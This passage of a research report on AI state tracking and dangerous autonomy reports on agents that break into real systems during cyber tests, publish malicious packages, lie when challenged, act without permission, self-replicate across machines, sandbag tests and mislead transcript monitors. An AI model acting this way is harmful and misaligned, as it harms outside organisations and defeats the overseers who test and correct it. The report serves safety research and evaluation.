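In the same comparison, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on tasks that test specific skills, but it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the long ranges. This slightly supports the idea that weaker tracking or planning holds a model back when it has to combine its skills in a long operation. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

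### Cyber tasks of eight hours and more

AISI also calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks, using self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. The longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours. To keep the results comparable over time, AISI gives each model only 2.5 million tokens per task. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth per year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI can't yet tell whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

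The two models also nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. So neither model can be losing track often in tasks of this kind. But in these tasks, as in METR's, little changes unless the agent changes it.

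### What more tokens buy

Before November 2025, a larger budget rarely helped agents much in cyberattacks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that many models soon stopped improving because they struggled with state tracking, recovery from failures and long-term planning.

AISI then worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, to give agents much larger token budgets. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The agents used compaction to continue beyond their context windows. On The Last Ones, the first Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

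A budget of 100 million tokens is smaller than it sounds, because it counts the model's entire input again on every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, and compaction cuts the input to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 130,000. The average input is then 70,000 tokens, so the budget allows about 1,400 turns and 24 compactions. An agent that still makes progress near the end has probably worked from a long series of summaries. If each summary had made its knowledge of the network much worse, that progress should have stopped much earlier.

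A rival explanation is that extra tokens mainly give the agent more attempts. A stuck agent can try the same step many times, and it can look up a fact it has lost. Progress also remains on the network, since a computer the agent has taken over stays taken over even if the agent forgets how it did it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to a target, even though it had no memory of that work.

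The steady gain per doubling can't show which explanation is right. If tasks vary enough in difficulty, repeated attempts by an agent with no memory would produce a similar curve.

A better test is to spend the same number of tokens in two ways. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. If extra tokens only bought extra attempts, the ten fresh starts should have done at least as well at every budget. These are the average results for six models at the largest budgets:

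| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

On the two sets of questions, fresh starts helped a lot. On the other three benchmarks, where the agent uses tools in an environment that keeps its changes, they helped by only 3 to 6 percentage points, and only near the largest budgets. At smaller budgets, one long run was better. Newer models also gained less from fresh starts, and Opus 4.6 did worse with them on TerminalBench. Long runs must therefore build up something valuable that is lost in a restart.

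A restart resets the environment as well as the agent's memory, so its effect may not come from erasing the memory. A tester could separate the two by erasing only the agent's notes and context while leaving a partly compromised network as it is. The comparison also included no cyber tasks, though an attack on a network is more like the command-line tasks than a set of medical questions.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved cyber tasks that earlier ones could not, with the most progress on the harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. If they had only become less prone to random slips, we would expect mostly the gain in consistency, so the newly solved harder tasks suggest that the models also became more skilled.

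### A network without a planted way in

AISI's earlier ranges contained weaknesses for the agent to find. Its newest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The agent has to gain administrative control over the research part of a fictional company's network.

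AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the typical effort:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
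| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results nearly rule out state tracking as a serious limit for GPT-6.2 Astra on this range. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. By the same reasoning as for METR's twelve-hour tasks, its tracking was probably adequate in at least 78% of runs, so perfect tracking could add at most 22 percentage points to its success rate. The runs were also long, with a median of 73.1 million tokens.

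GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and AISI's description of the newer models suggests why. The newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. These behaviors seem to reflect better problem-solving more than better state tracking. But the models also combined what they had learned from different systems, which an agent can't do over 15 hours if it keeps losing its findings.

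The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, that the network had automated protection but no response team, and that a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the clutter of an old company network. A larger network would give the agent more to keep track of.

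### Scenarios that record lost state

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes tests that explicitly check whether models lose track of state during multi-stage attacks. The attacks are based on real incidents, with simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Irregular records context drift as a type of failure, along with wrong choices between possible paths, dead-end plans and poor troubleshooting. It also counts how often a model assumes an impossible change of state, such as by acting as though it controls a computer it never reached. Irregular admits that its measurement of state tracking is still coarse and may miss gradual declines.

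Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates but doesn't say how many failures were of each type. It does compare whole scenarios with single tasks:

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

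GPT-6 Astra never failed at two of the three kinds of single task, yet it failed 41% of its attempts at whole scenarios. Poor state tracking could be the reason, but so could detection, since the scenarios include monitoring and the model evaded detection only about half the time. The scenarios may also require harder versions of the skills than the single tasks do.

GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, the unsolved one accounts for 10 of the 41 percentage points of failure, and about three quarters of the failures occurred in scenarios the model can complete. In METR's tests of GPT-5, by contrast, most failures were on tasks the model never solved. A model that sometimes loses track would produce the pattern Irregular found, but so would one with inconsistent judgement, or one that is sometimes detected and stopped.

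### An espionage campaign with false findings

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved critical steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that some outside researchers doubted the attack was so autonomous.

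Losing track does not seem to have been the main difficulty. The attackers' harness recorded each attack and combined results from different sessions, and Claude saved its findings in structured files, so operations could continue over several days without a person having to work out what had already happened. This supports Nijkamp and colleagues' view that a harness can supply much of the continuity a long operation needs.

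Anthropic names a different obstacle to full autonomy. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed.

This is a tracking failure only in the broad sense, because a better memory would only have preserved the error, as with Qwen's mistaken note in OptionWorld.

The 80% to 90% estimate also doesn't show how close the agents were to working alone. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The attack might have failed without that review, or the agents might have been able to finish alone and the attackers may have simply wanted control over a sensitive operation. It's unclear from Anthropic's account which explanation is right, and the models involved are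 now more than a year old.

### Copying itself to other computers

An agent that could copy itself to new computers would be hard to stop, because people would have to find every copy. When METR first tested this ability in 2023, simple agents completed only the easiest of 12 related tasks. METR later described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

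RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and keeping the copies running. On 15 of 20 kinds of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model can reach that threshold with only a 7% chance of success on each try. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

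RepliBench tested these abilities separately. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process in one run. The agent had to take control of a second computer, copy a model and its harness there and start the copy. The target had a single simple weakness and no defences. Claude can't copy its own weights, so the Claude agents copied the open model Qwen3.5-122B, while the Qwen agents copied themselves. This is how far the agents got, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

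| Share of runs that reached each stage | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled the target | 100% | 100% | 97% | 64% | 58% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% | 19% | 56% |
| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% | 19% | 33% |
| Copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% | 19% | 33% |

The three Claude models came out within ten months of each other. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but rarely got the copy to answer, and Opus 4.6 usually completed every stage. Each stage is a separate technical problem, so the improvement looks like growing skill, although the table doesn't show why any particular run failed.

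The results for Qwen3.5-122B give more support to the idea that state tracking was the limit. The researchers split the model's job between two agents so that the one breaking in would not fill its context window. The first agent took control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of those the second agent never started. When the second agent started but failed, it was usually because of a full context window or a transfer that took too long. Air and colleagues distinguish these failures from limits of the model's ability. Compaction might prevent many of the failures caused by a full window.

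In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from computer to computer three times, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This doesn't show that the model can do so reliably. If each copy succeeded at the main test's rate of one in three, only one chain in 27 would get that far.

However, a program can spread even if most of its attempts fail. If each copy makes k attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then each copy produces k × p new ones on average, and the number of copies grows when k × p is greater than 1. That takes four attempts per copy if p is one third, and 17 if p is 6%, which was Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the third computer in a chain.

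Each new copy also starts with an empty context and the original instructions, so it doesn't have to remember what happened on the previous computer. The chain of copies can grow without any one agent having to run for longer. Poor long-term state tracking is therefore weak protection against this kind of replication.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding targets. They told the agent which computer to attack. A real target would need graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, and few servers on the internet have them.

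### Money, skill, access and defenders

Money is not much of an obstacle to attempts of this size. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Renting the hardware for the Qwen models in the replication test costs between $1 and $8 an hour. In Sperisen and colleagues' study, Claude Code solved a whole set of hacking exercises for less than $20, including the harder ones that most people with a 2025 chatbot and eight hours had struggled with.

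Skill still limits agents on the hardest targets. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on current, real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. Irregular says the model was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully.

The tests are weaker evidence about access. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the network. AISI also switched off safeguards that public versions of GPT-6.2 Astra have. Neither AISI's ranges nor the replication tests include identity checks, so success in them doesn't show that current models can pass the checks that models struggled with in RepliBench.

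Active defenders are the most important omission for judging state tracking. In The Last Ones, an agent pays no penalty for setting off an alarm, so it can repeat a failed step as often as its budget allows. Real defenders can end the attack. Suppose the agent completes a difficult step with probability s on each try, and each failed try gets it caught with probability d. Its chance of completing the step before anyone catches it is:

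P = s / (s + d × (1 − s))

Now suppose that better state tracking would raise s from 0.2 to 0.4, because the agent would stop repeating attempts that had already failed:

| Chance that a failed try gets the agent caught | P with s = 0.2 | P with s = 0.4 | Gain from better tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 0.1 | 71% | 87% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57% | 24 points |

An agent with unlimited tries eventually succeeds if no one is defending the network, so better state tracking only saves tokens. Tracking can determine whether an attack succeeds when there are defenders, and it is also harder because defenders make changes the agent can't see. Results from undefended ranges therefore probably understate how much state tracking matters in an attack on a well-defended network.

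## Can losing track cause harm instead of preventing it?

An intruder's agent that loses track of a defended network will probably fail. But an agent doing permitted work can also lose track, and its mistake may start an attack that nobody ordered. Each of its steps still works, but it takes them in the wrong place or without permission.

Losing track does more harm when the agent is more skilled. If the migrating agent wrongly believes that the database copy is complete, it does no damage if it can't work out how to erase the old server. A more skilled agent finds the right command and erases the server, and it may also delete the backups because a thorough clean-up includes them.

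### Wrong about where it is or what it may do

Three errors of this kind matter most for safety:

- The agent mistakes a real system for a test. It rehearses the migration on a copy of the shop, then runs the same commands on the live shop and still takes it for a rehearsal.
- The agent loses a restriction. On Monday the owner asked it to leave the invoices alone, and by Thursday a summary has dropped the request.
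- The agent acts on permission that has lapsed or that nobody gave. The owner lends it an administrator password for Saturday night, and it is still using the password on Monday. Or it finds a password in a file and assumes that it may use it because it works.

Many mistakes about the world cause a visible failure, such as a failed login when the agent has the wrong password. These three errors often don't, because a forbidden command works as well as a permitted one. The agent then has little chance of noticing and repairing them.

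An agent that understands its situation correctly can do the same damage if it knows that a system is real and off limits and goes ahead anyway. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a framework based on methods from safety-critical industries, distinguishes errors of observation and understanding from errors of decision and execution. Better state tracking would mainly prevent accidents that start with errors of observation or understanding. Investigators can test which kind of error occurred by correcting the agent's understanding of the situation and seeing whether it behaves differently.

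### The UK test of July 2026

AISI had an accident of its own while comparing two cyber ranges. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

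In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

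The evidence about what the agents believed is mixed. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), indicates that the agent chose the software project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to its task. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded in its reasoning that the site hosting the project was "genuinely real", but it seems to have taken the developers for part of the scenario. It also denied wrongdoing when somebody called the code malicious. The denial may suggest that it knew it was doing wrong, though an agent might also lie to people it believed were fictional to win a game.

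AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. So the incident doesn't clearly show that the agent misunderstood its situation, or that it understood and pursued the task anyway.

Another false belief contributed in some runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the task had no solution within the intended scope. This explains only part of what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people or use the open internet this way, so they had no explicit restriction to lose track of.

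### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic concluded in July that the models had mostly acted on the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

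In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

The September assessment is more informative because the researchers reran the models from key moments, changing the evidence the models saw. The results differ by model.

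Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real machines installed it. The model used login details from one of those machines to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation. But other copies of Mythos 5, shown each result on its own, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

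The researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to this plan. The share of reruns in which it mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of them. Telling it explicitly that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This suggests that the model acted mainly because it was pursuing the task, since noticing the warning signs wasn't enough to stop it.

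The model's false reasoning that nothing was real also misled one of Anthropic's systems for reviewing transcripts. The system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the transcripts included that reasoning, and about half when the researchers removed it.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. It had spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended system when it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers asked at various points whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. But it also answered yes 75% of the time when they asked whether it had authorisation. They then tested which of these beliefs mattered:

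| Information added before the rerun | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This is the clearest case of an agent acting on permission that nobody gave. Giving it more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but correcting its belief about what it was permitted to do stopped the attack. The model could have corrected that belief itself, since it always acknowledged that its actions weren't permitted when the researchers asked who had authorised them. But it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

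In the third incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, which the model had not expected. The model went looking for the machine, reached the real internet and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether it was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

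That was partly luck, since the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when the statement said that everything was simulated. Its behaviour therefore depended on what it believed about the situation, and the evidence suggests that this belief was mistaken. Bias helped to sustain the mistake, because a separate copy of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to indicate a real internet, compared with 31% during the run.

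An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. Between those attempts, it broke into another organisation's machine, which it apparently took for part of the exercise. This incident also seems to have come from the model misunderstanding its situation, but Anthropic has studied it less closely.

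A way to quit the task might have prevented some of this harm, even without better tracking. When the researchers told the internal research model how to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic made these findings about its own models and relied heavily on language models to classify their answers. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

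### Cases from OpenAI

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the newest cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

In the best-known case, an agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June during a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

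An agent doing health research has less reason than one in a hacking exercise to think that a government website is simulated. But the agent in this case may have assumed that it was allowed to use anything it could reach, or it may have known that the files were off limits. The facts fit both explanations, so they don't clearly show whether it misunderstood its situation.

The evidence that an agent kept going despite understanding its situation is stronger for a long-running model that OpenAI tested internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. An agent that looks for a way around a barrier has presumably noticed it. The same is true of the Hugging Face attack,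 in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of whole runs.

Another possible case came from a test by Irregular on 29 July. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that a misconfiguration let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, where they exploited a real domain. OpenAI said the models mistakenly believed they were still in a test environment. Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July but withdrew it after reruns, so OpenAI's explanation needs to be tested with similar reruns.

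### Do agents lose their restrictions?

Nobody had given the agents in the AISI and Anthropic incidents a clear restriction that they could later forget. Anthropic did, however, test how long a restriction would influence Mythos 5. The researchers took points in its run shortly before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next decision:

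| Turns since the reminder | Share of reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they analysed in depth. The reminder had lost influence while the model carried on with what it was doing. The model's memory had not filled up, since the reminder was only three turns back and still in its input. This resembles the self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiments.

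The table makes restrictions look more fragile than they probably are, because the turns after the reminder came from the original run. The model therefore saw a history in which it had already ignored the reminder up to three times. An agent that had really received the reminder could have stopped at each of those turns. If the four rates applied in sequence, the chance that it would continue through all four decisions would be:

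0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.60 ≈ 0.015

That is only 1.5%, but an agent that ignored the reminder would probably also have written a justification, which could make it less likely to stop later.

The experiment also does not show whether an agent still follows a restriction days after receiving it. To test that, researchers would have to state the restriction at the start, let the agent do harmless work for different lengths of time, and then give it a chance to break the restriction. They would also have to compare runs with and without compaction.

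The original Mythos 5 run provides a little evidence about compaction. The researchers stopped the model at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model chose its plan, then fell to between 5% and 25%. It fell almost to zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. This suggests that a summary can change an agent's account of its situation in either direction, perhaps by dropping its doubts or its arguments against them. But with one run and two compactions, we can't tell how much of the change came from the summaries.

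Permissions can go wrong in similar ways. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists several failures that other researchers have described. Agents may reuse an old authorisation without checking it, or forget to revoke temporary access when they finish. They may also mistake a claim for an approval after a summary drops the claim's source. For example, a colleague writes to the migrating agent, "I expect the owner is fine with deleting the old invoices", and the summary keeps only "owner is fine with deleting the old invoices". The list doesn't show how common these failures are.

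One easy precaution is to word restrictions as instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the agent then finds a working connection, the instruction still applies, whereas being told it has no access would give it a reason to think the internet it has found is simulated.

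The reminder experiment also suggests that harnesses should repeat important restrictions at the end of every input. Most restrictions are short, so this would add little text to each input. But Mythos 5 ignored even the most recent reminder 10% of the time, so blocking the agent's access to the invoices is safer.

### Fewer accidents, more completed attacks

A toy model shows how skill and state tracking affect the risk. Let p be the probability that an agent is skilled enough to reach a step that could do serious damage, and e the probability that it is wrong about the situation at that point. The agent causes an accident with probability p × e if its user is honest, and completes the attack with probability p × (1 − e) if its user is an attacker.

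| Agent | p | e | Accidents per honest run | Completed attacks per malicious run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 7% |
| Skilled, with better tracking | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 81% |
| Equally skilled, with excellent tracking | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8% | 88.2% |

The skilled agent loses track a third as often as the weak one but reaches the dangerous step nine times as often, so it causes three times as many accidents. Accidents can therefore become more common even while state tracking improves.

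Reducing the rate of tracking failures from 0.1 to 0.02 without changing skill cuts accidents by four fifths and raises completed attacks by less than a tenth, though each change is 7.2 percentage points. Which matters more depends on how many runs are malicious and how much damage an attack does. If one run in 10,000 is malicious, better tracking does more harm than good only if the average completed attack is more than about 10,000 times as damaging as the average accident. That could be true if most accidents destroy a few hours' work and the worst attacks shut down hospitals.

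The model assumes the agent loses track equally often in both kinds of run. Real attackers probably have more to gain from better tracking, at least on defended networks. The model also treats every accident as a tracking failure, which the Mythos 5 case contradicts.

Some training may reduce accidents without helping attackers much. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. A model that interprets evidence more fairly should understand its situation more accurately, and this training doesn't obviously make it better at breaking into systems.

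Newer models also behave better in simulated versions of the incidents. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning described the environment as simulated. It was in fact simulated, so it is hard to predict from these results what they would do on the real internet.

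An agent that could reliably tell a test from reality, and cared about the difference, would not have published the package on PyPI. But this ability can also be dangerous. Anthropic warns that future models may recognise when somebody is testing them and behave better only then. A misaligned agent that understood its situation could pass every safety test and still attack real systems afterwards.

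## Would better state tracking give early warning of dangerous autonomy?

State tracking is a natural candidate for a leading indicator of dangerous autonomy, because long harmful operations depend on it and testers can measure it with harmless tasks. To be useful, a leading indicator needs:

- a causal link, so that whatever raises the score also makes the danger more likely
- enough lead time to prepare
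- resistance to saturation and gaming, so that the score still distinguishes between models when nearly all of them do well, or when somebody has a reason to influence it
- a threshold tied to an action, so that people have decided in advance what they will do when a model reaches it

State tracking is causally but loosely linked to dangerous autonomy. An agent that loses track of the state of a defended network will probably fail to break into it. However, an agent can track state perfectly and still lack the skill for the next step, and some harmful operations are too short for tracking to matter much. Better tracking also prevents some accidents, so a rising score is partly good news. A tracking score would therefore need other measurements alongside it, even if it met the other three requirements.

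### How much time would it give?

There is no long record of state-tracking scores, so time horizons are the best available guide to how fast they might rise. If horizons double every D months, the time between a warning and the danger is:

lead time = D × log₂(danger level / warning level)

Suppose that agents become dangerous at a time horizon of 80 hours, that companies start preparing at 10 hours, and that testing and building safeguards takes eight months. These numbers are invented. The danger level is three doublings above the warning level, which gives these results:

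| Doubling time | Lead time | Time left after preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 16 months |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 11 months | 3 months |

The first two doubling times are AISI's estimates for cyber tasks from November 2025 and February 2026, and the third is the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons. A company that had planned with the first estimate would have lost ten months of lead time when AISI revised it.

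The measurements may also be too rough to give early warning. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from warning to danger in the example. Progress also comes in jumps. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon about 1.3 doublings longer, so three such releases would more than cover that distance.

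Delays in measurement reduce the lead time. METR warns that it may not have a measurement for some time after a model's release, and that it skips some releases entirely. A model can also cause trouble before its release. When its staff used a long-running model internally, OpenAI found new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

### The forecasting record

Good forecasts could make up for a late indicator, but some recent forecasts have been far too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. This already allowed for faster growth than the long-term trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours,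 it solved 14 at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

Her guess had moved by two doublings in under two months. In the example above, an error of that size would cut the warning by two thirds.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The sample is small, but it's worrying that this miss was on the benchmark closest to a dangerous ability.

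Cotra also underestimated AI revenue for 2025, which is a less direct sign of progress. She expected annualised revenue to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspects the starting figure was too low, which would make her forecast only somewhat too cautious.

One response is to set the warning level lower. If forecasts can be wrong by two doublings, a company that wants three doublings of warning should start preparing five doublings below the danger level, at 2.5 hours instead of 10. Leading models passed 2.5 hours in the second half of 2025, so the company would have started preparing then and might have spent a lot on safeguards it didn't yet need. Accepting that risk is probably right when the harm is severe, but the lower threshold is harder to defend inside a company that is falling behind competitors.

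### Saturation and gaming

Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so there is little room for improvement. A time horizon has no maximum score, but estimates of it quickly become less certain once models solve the longest tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

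Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. Time horizons therefore get harder to measure as measuring them becomes more important. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November update.

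Testers can always make state-tracking tasks longer, because a program can generate a running sum with 10,000 steps or a game history of four million tokens, along with the correct answer at every point. Nobody has to time how long a human takes. But the tasks that are easiest to lengthen are the least like a cyberattack. In 2025, GPT-5 could already add more than 2,000 numbers in one turn, which gave little indication of how long it could keep track of a computer network.

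Any threshold with serious consequences is vulnerable to gaming. A company that must delay a release when its model's score is too high has a reason to test the model in a poor harness. A model might also hold back during a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. Better state tracking could make sandbagging easier, because an agent that keeps an accurate picture of its situation is more likely to notice that it's being tested.

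### What safety frameworks watch now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "long-range autonomy", a concept close to dangerous autonomy, as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to complete a seriously harmful operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

However, OpenAI has not set a threshold for long-range autonomy. It lists the ability as a Research Category, meaning it studies the risk and may add formal requirements later. The abilities with thresholds are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for a threshold, an ability must have a plausible path to severe harm and tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must also be impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that its account of how long-range autonomy leads to harm was not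 mature enough.

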